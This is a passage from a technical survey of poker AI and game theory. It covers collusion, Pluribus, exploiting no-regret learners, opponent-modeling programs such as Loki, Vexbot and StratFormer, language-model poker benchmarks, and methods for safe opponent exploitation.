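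A player can also lose because the others act together. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, they are in a Nash equilibrium and average 0. Now suppose two of them secretly share a list of random choices, so that they always match. Each still plays heads half the time, but the third player now differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average, whatever strategy the third player uses. This is a correlated equilibrium, because the partners would lose money by breaking the agreement and the third player gains nothing from any swap. All three players can therefore have zero swap regret while one keeps losing to the other two.

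The opponents can cause this loss without any agreement. If both always choose heads, the random player also loses 1 per round. The random player could avoid this loss by switching to heads, and a no-regret learner would do so.

A no-regret learner still has one individual guarantee, which is that its long-run average payoff is at least what it could secure if all the other players were a single opponent trying to hurt it. This amount is the game value in a two-player zero-sum game, but −1 in the coin game. In six-player poker it is at least −250 mbb/game, the average cost of folding every hand and losing only the forced bets. A guarantee this low is of little use to someone who hopes to make money.

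Computing the best play for or against a team is also hard. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate during play, such as colluding poker players. Such a team acts like a single player who forgets one partner's cards when it is the other partner's turn. This forgetting means the team lacks the perfect recall that CFR needs, and it makes finding an equilibrium NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it efficiently in every game. Carminati and colleagues convert the problem into a game with perfect recall. The conversion works well when the partners' private information differs little, but it can make the game exponentially larger.

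### Pluribus

Because no equilibrium guarantee was available for six-player no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm aimed instead to beat elite professionals consistently. Their program, Pluribus, first computes a blueprint strategy through self-play with Monte Carlo CFR, using no human data. This took eight days on one 64-core server with less than 512 gigabytes of memory, and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus follows the blueprint only in the first of the four betting rounds and then searches for a better strategy as it plays.

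Libratus searched to the end of the hand, which would take too long with six players. Pluribus stops earlier, so it has to estimate what each position is worth where the search stops. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why a single estimate per position fails. If the first player chooses in secret, and the search stops there on the assumption that the second player will play each move a third of the time, then rock, paper and scissors all look worth 0. The program might therefore always choose rock, and an opponent could beat it with paper.

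Pluribus instead assumes that every player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. An unbalanced strategy scores badly in this search because at least one of the four is likely to beat it. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) estimates that stopping the search early reduced the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. During matches, Pluribus ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus.

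Pluribus's search is a form of unsafe subgame solving, so it could fail badly even in a two-player game. To reduce this risk, Pluribus always starts the search from the beginning of the current betting round and allows for the possibility that opponents have changed their strategies at any point since then.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker:

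| Format | Hands | Pluribus's winnings (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

Thirteen professionals took turns in the first format. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias lost 40 mbb/game (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20). Ferguson's loss is not statistically significant on its own.

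These results make it likely that Pluribus was the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Even after a correction that removes much of the luck, a two-sided 95 percent interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. The professionals played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000, and including those hands would have raised the average to 50.9 mbb/game.

All this evidence comes from matches, and Brown and Sandholm give no bound on Pluribus's exploitability. The organisers asked the professionals not to collude, as the rules of poker require, and the copies of Pluribus had no way to collude deliberately. The experiments therefore did not test Pluribus against several opponents working together. They also did not test it against an opponent with far more than 10,000 hands to study its fixed strategy.

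### How to profit from a learner

A program that keeps learning during play can also be exploited by an opponent who influences what it learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls this opponent the optimizer and compares the optimizer's winnings with its Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy first and letting the other player choose a best response.

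An optimizer can get essentially this amount from any no-regret learner by playing the committed strategy in every round, slightly adjusted to break ties, because the learner soon finds the best response. Against many common learners, the optimizer can get even more. In the following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the optimizer chooses the row and the learner the column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

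| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom exactly half the time, the learner can respond with Right, and the optimizer averages 0. No other commitment does better, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

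Now suppose that they play 1,000 rounds and that the learner always chooses the column with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The learner's choices depend on these running totals:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's choice up to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right |

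For the last 450 rounds, Middle is the best response to the optimizer's play, but its losses in the first half keep its total below Right's. The learner therefore keeps playing Right, and the optimizer earns 2 each time, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. This average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks toward 0.

The learner ends with no regret, because it earned 0 in total and the best fixed column would also have earned 0. Its swap regret is large, however, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right.

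Multiplicative weights and several other popular algorithms behave much like this learner, because they rarely choose an action whose total is clearly lower than another's. Deng and colleagues prove that the strategy works against all such "mean-based" algorithms. In this game, it also works against regret matching. The original result, which Hartline recounts, was that a seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm can collect almost all that the goods are worth to the buyer, more than any fixed selling rule could earn.

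### Why low swap regret prevents this

This follows from grouping the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, each action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where the learner used it. Within each group, the optimizer therefore earns about what it could have earned by committing to that average play. That is at most the Stackelberg value, so the optimizer's average over all rounds is also at most about that value.

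Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection when the learner has only two actions or the game is constant-sum, as two-player poker is. With two actions, the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. In a constant-sum game, the optimizer's Stackelberg value equals the game value, and the usual regret bound prevents the optimizer from winning more.

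The protection can take a long time to become useful. In one of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimizer can earn 1 per round against a learner with average swap regret ε, however small ε is. Low swap regret can also help the optimizer find its best commitment. The 2023 paper *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* describes a game in which finding it takes polynomially many rounds in the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially many against mean-based learners.

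### Recent work on learners that resist manipulation

A learning algorithm's "menu" is the set of all long-run joint distributions that an optimizer can bring about by playing against it. An optimizer who knows the algorithm picks the distribution it prefers. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) proved that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so the choice among them makes no strategic difference in the long run. They also proved that no other algorithm does at least as well as these against every optimizer and clearly better against some, but that multiplicative weights can be improved on in this way.

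A learner that is hard to manipulate may still earn less than it could against the opponents it expects to meet. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) treats the choice of algorithm as an optimisation problem over menus. It gives an efficient method for maximising a learner's payoff against whichever of several types of optimizer is worst for it.

Games with hidden information, such as poker, require more than ordinary low swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a stronger measure, profile swap regret, and proves that a learner in a broad class of games resists manipulation exactly when this measure is low. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that keep it low.

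All these results concern a single learner. But *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners need not settle on a Nash equilibrium with each other. The optimizer can still guarantee the Stackelberg value calculated for learners who respond with a correlated equilibrium.

Several learners can also be manipulated jointly even when each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two learners who run the same algorithm. Each learner does better by matching the optimizer's choice of 0 or 1, while the optimizer gets a payoff when the learners' choices differ. The optimizer's average payoff is highest, at about 0.5 per round, when both learners choose at random, and it can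 keep them choosing at random by alternating 0 and 1. If it repeats any fixed random mix, even a fair coin, chance imbalances push both learners towards the same choice often enough to reduce its payoff by a constant amount per round. The optimizer therefore gets a higher payoff by planning its moves over time than it would from any fixed strategy.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that prevent this. In each round, the learners compare the joint record so far with a set of acceptable outcomes. These are the outcomes in which the learners play a Nash equilibrium with each other, given what the optimizer does. The learners then solve an auxiliary game in which an imaginary optimizer tries to push the record further from that set, and they play their parts of its equilibrium. The distance from the set shrinks at least as fast as √(2/T). The learners need to know one another's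 payoffs but not the optimizer's, and they don't have to share random numbers.

Solving for a Nash equilibrium in every round takes a lot of computation, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this. They take any two-player game and add an optimizer whose best action has a payoff equal to the most either learner could gain by switching actions. If the learners can keep the optimizer's average payoff near zero, they must be close to a Nash equilibrium in many rounds, so their play would reveal an approximate equilibrium. Fast learners of this kind could therefore be used to find Nash equilibria quickly in all two-player games, which standard assumptions in complexity theory rule out.

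The joint protection also depends on every learner following the procedure. Collina and colleagues add a test that lets each learner detect when its payoffs are no longer consistent with the others following it. The learner then switches to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm, which keeps its own swap regret low but no longer protects the group.

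## How poker programs model their opponents

A no-regret learner responds to its opponents only through the payoffs it gets. An opponent-modeling program records what a player does, estimates that player's strategy from the record, and plays whatever earns the most against the estimate. The University of Alberta's first poker programs worked this way.

### Loki and Poki

Loki played limit hold'em at tables of up to ten players. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) reports that, for each opponent, Loki stored a weight for every pair of cards that opponent might hold. It based the starting weights on how often the opponent played a hand at all. Someone who calls with only 30 percent of hands probably has a good one, so Loki gave strong hands a weight of 1, weak hands 0.01, and hands near the cutoff a weight in between.

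Each later bet changed the weights. Suppose Loki estimated from an opponent's record that the opponent bets with hands of strength 0.6 or better, give or take 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would multiply the weight of a hand of strength s by a factor of (s − 0.4)/0.4, kept between 0.01 and 1. If the first three public cards are a three, a four and a jack, a pair of fives has a strength of 0.74, and its weight falls only from 0.70 to 0.60. Queen-ten was promising before those cards appeared and had a weight of 0.90, but its strength is now 0.22, so its weight falls to 0.01. Loki used the weighted hands to estimate its own chance of winning.

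In one test, a copy of Loki with these models played 100,000 hands against nine copies of a simpler version. It won about $5,000 in a game with $2 and $4 bets, or 25 mbb/game, while the others lost over $550 each on average. Those nine opponents never changed how they played, but human players on the internet did, and some had already learned to exploit patterns in Loki's play.

Loki sorted opponents' actions only by betting round and by how many bets they faced. Poki, its rewritten version, needed a more detailed record. In *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Davidson, Billings and colleagues trained a small neural network on past hands. It predicted a player's next action correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the old method. Two of its most useful inputs were the player's previous action and the amount they had last needed to call. Adding just these two to Poki's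 tables raised the accuracy to 72 percent.

In online games for play money, the change raised Poki's winnings at the entry level from about 90 to 220 mbb/game. At the advanced level they stayed at 80 to 90, which the researchers thought was partly due to bad luck. But the new model also gave more weight to each action, which made it easier to fool. Strong players noticed that they could avoid raising early with a very good hand and raise late instead.

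### PsOpti and Vexbot

In 2003 the Alberta group took the opposite approach with PsOpti, which kept no record of its opponents. The group used linear programming to compute PsOpti's strategy from an abstraction of two-player limit hold'em that reduced the game from 10^18 positions to about 10^7. PsOpti clearly beat the earlier programs. One experienced player who lost to it was convinced it had worked out how they played. Gautam Rao, a leading online professional, beat it by 48 mbb/game over about 7,000 hands, too few to be conclusive.

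Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2006), in *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games*, quote the expert's verdict on PsOpti: "Once you add opponent modeling to it, it will kill everyone." Their next program, Vexbot, modelled its opponents again. It searches through every way the betting could continue, using its record of the opponent's play. At each of the opponent's decisions, it looks up how often the opponent has folded, called or raised after the same sequence of bets. At each showdown, it looks up how strong the opponent's hands have been after that sequence.

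Suppose the pot holds 4 units in the last round. Vexbot bets 2, and the opponent raises by 2. In the past, 20 percent of this opponent's raises in this situation have been bluffs, and Vexbot's hand can beat only a bluff. Folding leaves Vexbot 4 units down for the hand. Calling makes a pot of 12, of which Vexbot has put in 6, so its expected result is 0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6 units. That is a smaller loss than folding, so Vexbot calls. It would fold if fewer than one raise in six were a bluff. An equilibrium opponent would bluff on exactly one raise in six, which would make calling and folding equally good for Vexbot.

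The difficulty is getting enough data. For each player, 6,561 betting sequences end in a showdown, and most of them are rare. Vexbot therefore also uses results from similar sequences, such as those with the same total number of raises, and relies on them less as exact matches build up. It gradually gives old observations less weight, because good players change their style. If each new observation counts for 5 percent of the total, the latest 20 carry about 63 percent of the weight.

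Billings and colleagues ran matches of at least 40,000 hands against Sparbot (the public version of PsOpti) and several weaker programs. The table gives winnings in mbb/game, with a standard deviation of about 30.

| Opponent | Vexbot | Sparbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sparbot | 52 | – |
| Hobbybot (designed to beat Poki) | 349 | 33 |
| Jagbot (fixed rules) | 477 | 59 |
| Poki | 601 | 93 |
| Always calls | 1,042 | 474 |
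| Always raises | 2,983 | 1,354 |

Vexbot won far more than Sparbot did from every weak program. But it usually needed several thousand hands to find a way to beat Sparbot, even though Sparbot never changed its strategy. Against people, Vexbot beat three intermediate players and lost to an expert by 22 mbb/game, but these matches were so short that luck could have decided the results.

### Bayes' Bluff

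Vexbot starts with little information about a new opponent and has trouble learning from hands that end in a fold, because nobody sees the opponent's cards. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes a program that handles both problems. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all the strategies the opponent might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every hand.

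Let β be a possible strategy, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the opponent's actions in a hand. If the opponent shows cards D at the end, the probability of β is multiplied by

product over i of β(bᵢ | D),

the probability that β would take those actions with those cards. If the hand ends in a fold, the program adds up the same product for every hand D′ that the opponent could have held:

sum over D′ of product over i of β(bᵢ | D′).

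It then rescales the probabilities of all the strategies so that they sum to 1.

In the bluffing game from the first section, suppose the caller thinks the bettor is equally likely to be honest (never bluffs) or wild (always bluffs). The bettor bets, the caller folds, and nobody shows any cards. An honest bettor bets half the time and a wild one every time, so the probability that the bettor is wild rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the caller had called and seen a worthless hand, it would be certain that the bettor was wild. If it had seen an unbeatable hand, the probability would have stayed at 1/2, since both types always bet those hands.

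Southey and colleagues compared three ways to respond to such beliefs:

- The Bayesian best response earns the most on average over all the possible strategies. In the example, the bettor's average bluffing frequency is 2/3, which is more than the equilibrium's 1/2, so the caller calls.
- The program can instead play a best response to the single most probable strategy. In the example, it treats the bettor as wild and calls.
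- In Thompson sampling, the program picks one strategy at random according to its probability and plays a best response to that. In the example, it calls on two thirds of hands and folds on the rest.

They tested all three in Leduc hold'em with 1,000 strategies drawn from a very broad prior. Within 20 hands, one strategy became much more probable than the others, so the three methods played almost identically. Over 200 hands, all three won more than Vexbot's method against opponents drawn from the same prior. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of opponents is the most favourable test possible for a Bayesian program. Vexbot's method could also wrongly estimate that the opponent always had a winning hand. It would then start folding, so the cards that would have corrected the estimate were never shown.

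Full hold'em is harder because a player almost never meets the same information set twice, so the prior has to specify how a player's behaviour in one situation relates to their behaviour in others. Southey and colleagues used a model designed by a poker expert, with five parameters per player, such as how often the player bluffs compared with the theoretical optimum. With this prior, Thompson sampling did about as well as Vexbot's method over 200 hands.

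### Why equilibrium programs took over

A match against a person may last only a few hundred hands, many of which end without a showdown. If the opponent also changes style, the program has to discount its older data, which leaves it with even less to learn from. Southey and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that opponents never change, though they call this unrealistic.

An opponent can also exploit a program by misleading its model. If the caller in the bluffing game decides that the bettor always bluffs, its best response is to call every bet. A bettor who encouraged that belief can then stop bluffing and earn 1 per hand instead of 0.75. Restricted responses, the subject of the next section, limit such losses.

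Equilibrium programs need no data about their opponents. Researchers could improve them with better algorithms and more computing power, and from 2007 CFR made it possible to solve much larger abstractions. As more entrants in poker competitions used these methods, they also had fewer weaknesses to exploit. In 2012 the Alberta group entered a limit program that computed new strategies during play to exploit its opponents, and it came fourth on total winnings. A member of the group wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* that their approximate equilibrium would often have done better. According to *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), the three-player limit champions from 2009 to 2012 all used average strategies from CFR, even though CFR does not guarantee an equilibrium with three players.

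### Two ways to score a competition

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs in two ways. The total-winnings rule ranked them by their average winnings against the whole field. Under the elimination rule, the organisers repeatedly removed the program with the worst results and recalculated the scores without it, until one program remained. Exploiting weak programs raises a program's score under the first rule, but under the second those winnings no longer count once the weak programs are removed.

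The two rules produced different winners in two-player no-limit hold'em in 2012. Alberta's Hyperborean did not lose a match and won by elimination, while Little.Rock won on total winnings by taking a lot of chips from some of the weaker entrants. There was a similar split in limit hold'em in 2010, when PULPO won on total winnings and Rockhopper won by elimination (Computer Poker Research Group, 2010).

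The gap was larger still for PokerBot5 in 2017. It averaged 327 mbb/game against the whole field, almost level with the winner's 330, according to *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, which Waugh (2017) published for the organisers. Under elimination it came fifth, losing an average of 209 mbb/game to the four programs above it.

The elimination rule rewards programs for not losing to the other strong entrants, which is a much weaker standard than being unexploitable. Rockhopper finished ahead of the Hyperborean programs even though it was more than twice as exploitable as they were, as measured earlier.

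The competition format also gave programs few hands in which to learn an opponent's play. In the first competition, in 2006, the organisers reset every program after each match of 1,000 hands, according to Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. Vexbot had needed several times that many hands to learn to beat Sparbot.

### Polaris against professionals

Alberta's Polaris combined several fixed strategies and could switch between them. In July 2007 it played limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver. Each man played a separate copy of Polaris at the same time, and the cards dealt to the human at one table went to the program at the other, which cancelled some of the luck. Over four matches of 500 hands, Polaris drew one, won one and lost two. One of the losses was by a version designed to learn which style worked best, while the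 versions in the other three matches played fixed approximations of an equilibrium.

A stronger version of Polaris, which was better at choosing among its strategies, played six professionals in Las Vegas in July 2008. It won three matches, lost two and drew one, and finished 195 big blinds ahead after 6,000 hands. That is 33 mbb/game, about half a standard error for that many independent hands of limit hold'em. Duplicate dealing reduces the noise, but the result is still weak evidence that Polaris was better than the professionals, and even weaker evidence that its learning helped.

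### Models that learn how to model

Recent programs use a neural network trained to recognise a new opponent's habits and respond to them during play. StratFormer, presented in April 2026, uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. At every decision by either player, the network receives the cards visible to it, the pot, the latest actions, and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. One part of the network predicts the opponent's next action, and another chooses StratFormer's own.

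Caen and colleagues trained it in two phases. At first it played an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents. Then it learned to exploit them, with training targets that mixed the equilibrium strategy with a best response. The weight on the equilibrium was

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.4),

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against an opponent with ε of 0.4 or more, StratFormer trained only on the best response.

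They then tested it in Leduc hold'em against 12 new opponents of the same general kinds. Some of the results, in big blinds per hand, were:

| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | StratFormer won | Equilibrium strategy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildly aggressive | 1.26 | 0.839 | 0.018 |
| Loose and aggressive | 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.027 |
| Calls somewhat too often | 0.23 | −0.165 | 0.006 |
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.086 | −0.037 |

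StratFormer did better than the equilibrium strategy against 8 of the 12 opponents, and its average gain across all 12 was 0.106. About two thirds of the total gain came from playing the wildly aggressive player, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer lost to the frequent caller because it bluffed a player who rarely folds.

The StratFormer paper describes its program as nearly as safe as an equilibrium because it lost only about 0.05 more than the equilibrium strategy when each played against an equilibrium opponent. But the paper does not measure StratFormer's exploitability. In the bluffing game, a highly exploitable player who calls every bet would pass the same test.

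In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave their network the full record of earlier hands rather than summary statistics. They trained it against strong and weak past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Leduc hold'em it won about 1 big blind per hand from the flawed players, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained only by self-play. It also exploited flawed players it had not met in training. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the network, its winnings fell by about half, good evidence that it was using what it had seen of each opponent. However, the flawed players in these tests followed fixed strategies, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against opponents who set traps or adapt.

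### Language models at the table

Language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, and researchers now test them against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) introduced a public version of the test for two-player no-limit hold'em. This version corrects the scores for luck, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands as it would without the correction.

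All the models that Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, report on lost to it. Some of the errors were very basic. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and described its hand as king-queen with no pair. Li and colleagues suggest that models know the right principles but often apply the wrong one. In their system, ordinary code identifies the situation, selects the relevant advice from a library written by poker experts, and narrows the choice of actions. The language model then makes the decision. The results, in mbb/game, were:

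| Model | Alone | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 XHigh | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

Slumbot, a strong older poker program, lost to the same opponent by 194 ± 41, so by May 2026 some language models without help were playing about as well as Slumbot. Even with PokerSkill, the best of them lost by slightly more than the 50 mbb/game that professionals aim to win.

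These matches don't test whether a language model can exploit a weak player. The scores mostly reflect how well a model avoids costly mistakes. PokerSkill's advice depends on the cards and betting in the current hand, not on what the opponent did in earlier hands.

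## How to exploit a weak opponent at limited risk

In the bluffing game from the first section, suppose the opponent calls only a quarter of all bets. A bettor who bluffs with half the worthless hands, as in equilibrium, still earns 0.75 per hand. A bettor who bluffs with all of them earns 0.875, because the opponent folds so often. But if the opponent notices and starts calling every bet, the bettor who always bluffs earns only 0.5, 0.25 below the game's value.

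The bettor can also choose a bluffing rate β between 1/2 and 1. Against this opponent, the gain over the game's value is (β − 1/2)/4, while the bettor's exploitability is (β − 1/2)/2. Every extra 0.01 of profit therefore adds 0.02 of exploitability. For example, bluffing with three quarters of the worthless hands gains 0.0625 and risks 0.125.

### Why the trade-off is curved in larger games

The risk a player takes for each unit of gain depends on how bad the opponent's error is. Against an opponent who calls with a frequency c below 1/2, constant bluffing gains (1 − 2c)/4 but always risks 0.25. If the opponent calls 49 percent of bets, the bettor risks 0.25 to gain 0.005.

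In larger games, the gain from exploiting an opponent, relative to the risk, varies between decisions. Suppose the players face the bluffing game in two equally common situations that both can tell apart. The opponent never calls in the first and calls 40 percent of bets in the second. Always bluffing in both situations gains 0.15 per hand on average and risks 0.25. Always bluffing in the first and playing the equilibrium strategy in the second gains 0.125 and risks 0.125, which is five sixths of the gain for half the risk. In a game with thousands of decisions, a graph of the best possible gain at each level of exploitability rises steeply at first and then flattens.

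The simplest compromise is to flip a coin, fair or biased, before each hand to choose between a best response and an equilibrium strategy. Johanson notes that gain then rises linearly with exploitability. In the example with two situations, a fair coin gains 0.075 at a risk of 0.125, but another strategy gains 0.125 at the same risk.

### Restricted Nash response

In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling defined a strategy as ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. The ideal compromise between profit and risk is an ε-safe best response, the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the opponent. Their method for finding one was too slow for large games, and they applied it only to rock-paper-scissors.

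Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced a practical method in 2007 called restricted Nash response. It changes the game so that, with probability p, the opponent has to follow a fixed model for the whole hand, and otherwise plays freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes this as two copies of the game, with a random choice between them at the start that only the opponent sees. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in an equilibrium of this larger game. A program can find it with CFR by minimising the player's regret against the model and the free opponent together.

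The free opponent always plays whatever hurts the player most, so a strategy guarantees the player

v + p × (gain against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

in the modified game, where v is the original game's value. The restricted Nash response makes this as large as possible. If another strategy gained more against the model without being more exploitable, it would score higher, so no such strategy exists. The response is therefore an ε-safe best response for some ε, provided the model is right.

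The formula also gives a limit on the risk. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability and a gain of at least zero, so it scores at least v. The restricted Nash response must score at least as high, so its exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times its gain against the model.

In the bluffing game, the trade-off between gain and risk is a straight line, so the restricted response changes abruptly as p rises. Against the opponent who calls a quarter of bets, constant bluffing gains 0.125 and risks 0.25, so the restricted response is the equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3 and constant bluffing when p is above it. In a game with a curved trade-off, the response changes more gradually.

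Johanson tested the method in limit hold'em against strategies that the Alberta group had produced earlier. For each target, the group built a model from observed hands and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response to it. They then played every response against eight opponents, including the target. Some of the results, in mbb/game, were:

| Target | Equilibrium strategy against target | Best response against target | Best response, average of all eight | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average of all eight |
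|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| Attack80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| Smallbot1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

The best responses did well against their targets and badly against almost everyone else. The restricted responses kept much of the profit in most cases, and none lost more than 45 mbb/game to any opponent. The restricted response for Smallbot1239 even won more against that program than the "best" response did, because the best response was exact only for a model of Smallbot1239.

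The equilibrium strategy averaged 56 mbb/game against the same eight opponents, about as much as most of the restricted responses did. A restricted response is therefore worth using only when the program has good reason to think it is facing the opponent that the response was built to exploit.

### Data-biased response

A restricted Nash response gives the best possible trade-off only if the model is correct. Johanson and Bowling tested what happens when it is wrong by modeling an overly aggressive strategy from records of its play. Where they had no observations, they assumed that the opponent would call. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the responses more exploitable and also less profitable against the real opponent. Even with a million hands, the responses overfit at high p, winning more from the model but doing markedly worse against the real opponent.

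The source of the hands also mattered. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless, because they included no examples of how it plays in situations it avoids. The researchers got better data by having it play Probe, a simple program that calls or raises at random and never folds. Playing against Probe forces the opponent into many more situations.

Their solution, data-biased response, replaces the single p with a separate one for each information set I. The opponent in the modified game takes action a with probability

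P(I) × model(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) × free(I, a),

where P(I) depends on how much evidence the program has about I, for instance on how often it has seen the opponent act there. Early in a hand, where observations are plentiful, P(I) can be high. Where the program has seen nothing, P(I) is zero and the opponent plays freely, so the program prepares for the worst instead of trusting a guess. Johanson reports that this works well even with very little data. The Alberta group later computed data-biased responses to several common types of opponent in advance, and had its program switch between them during a match.

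### Gifts

All these compromises put some of the game's value at risk. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm once conjectured that no program could exploit an opponent without taking this risk, but they later disproved this in work published in 2015. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) summarises and extends that work. A program can exploit an opponent safely if the opponent makes errors that lose money even to an equilibrium player, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. More exactly, an opponent's strategy is a gift if the player has at least one equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. The program can risk what it has already gained from these gifts.

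It keeps an account, k, which starts at zero. Before each hand, it computes a best response to its model of the opponent, and then works out how exploitable that response is. If the exploitability is no more than k, the program plays the response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the hand, it changes the account to

k + u(σ, τ) − v,

where σ is the strategy it just played and u(σ, τ) is what σ earns on average against τ. The strategy τ is the most damaging one the opponent could have been using, given the cards and actions that the program saw. The account therefore ignores lucky cards and counts only what the opponent's visible choices must have cost.

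Suppose the program is the caller in the bluffing game, both players show their cards after every hand, and the bettor checks an unbeatable hand. Against an equilibrium caller, the check earns the bettor 1, while a bet would have earned 1.5 on average. The bettor gave up 0.5, and unbeatable hands come up half the time, so the program adds 0.25 to its account. Folding to every bet has an exploitability of exactly 0.25, so the program can now do that for one hand if its model indicates that this bettor rarely bluffs. The account then grows by another 0.25 if the bettor checks a worthless hand, missing a bluff that would have worked, and falls back to zero if the bettor bets.

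The account can never go below zero, because a strategy with exploitability of at most k loses at most k relative to the game's value. It also never overstates the program's expected profit on average, because τ is at least as damaging as the opponent's real strategy. So even if the model is completely wrong, the program's expected total over any number of hands is at least the game's value times the number of hands.

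The caller who folds too often never gives the bettor a gift, because every calling frequency does equally well against an equilibrium bettor. The bettor can profit from the folding only by leaving equilibrium and bluffing more, which is never safe because there are no earlier gains to cover the risk. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts at all. Even an opponent who always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, so a strictly safe player can never switch to paper.

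### Weaker guarantees that allow more exploitation

McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule is slightly looser. It keeps a similar account but adds a small allowance every round, such as a constant divided by the number of rounds played so far. The total allowance grows without limit, which lets the program exploit opponents who never give gifts, but the average allowance per round shrinks to zero. Jeary and Turrini object that this guarantees safety only over infinitely many rounds, whereas real matches are finite.

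Jeary and Turrini address games where nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. They replace the game's value in the account with the worst-case payoff of whatever near-equilibrium strategy the program already has. The program is then guaranteed to do no worse than that strategy's worst case.

This change lets the bettor exploit a caller who folds too often, but it lowers the bettor's guarantee from 0.75 to 0.70. Suppose the bettor's imperfect strategy bluffs with 60 percent of worthless hands. This strategy earns 0.70 in the worst case, against someone who always calls, and 0.80 against someone who always folds. The bettor can therefore credit itself with the difference, 0.10, each time the opponent folds to a bet. After two folds, it has enough credit to play one hand with a strategy of constant bluffing, which has a worst case of 0.50.

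*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard called adaptation safety, which requires only that a program not become more exploitable when it tries to exploit an opponent. The paper argues that requiring perfect safety in these attempts is too strict, because programs for large games are exploitable anyway.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

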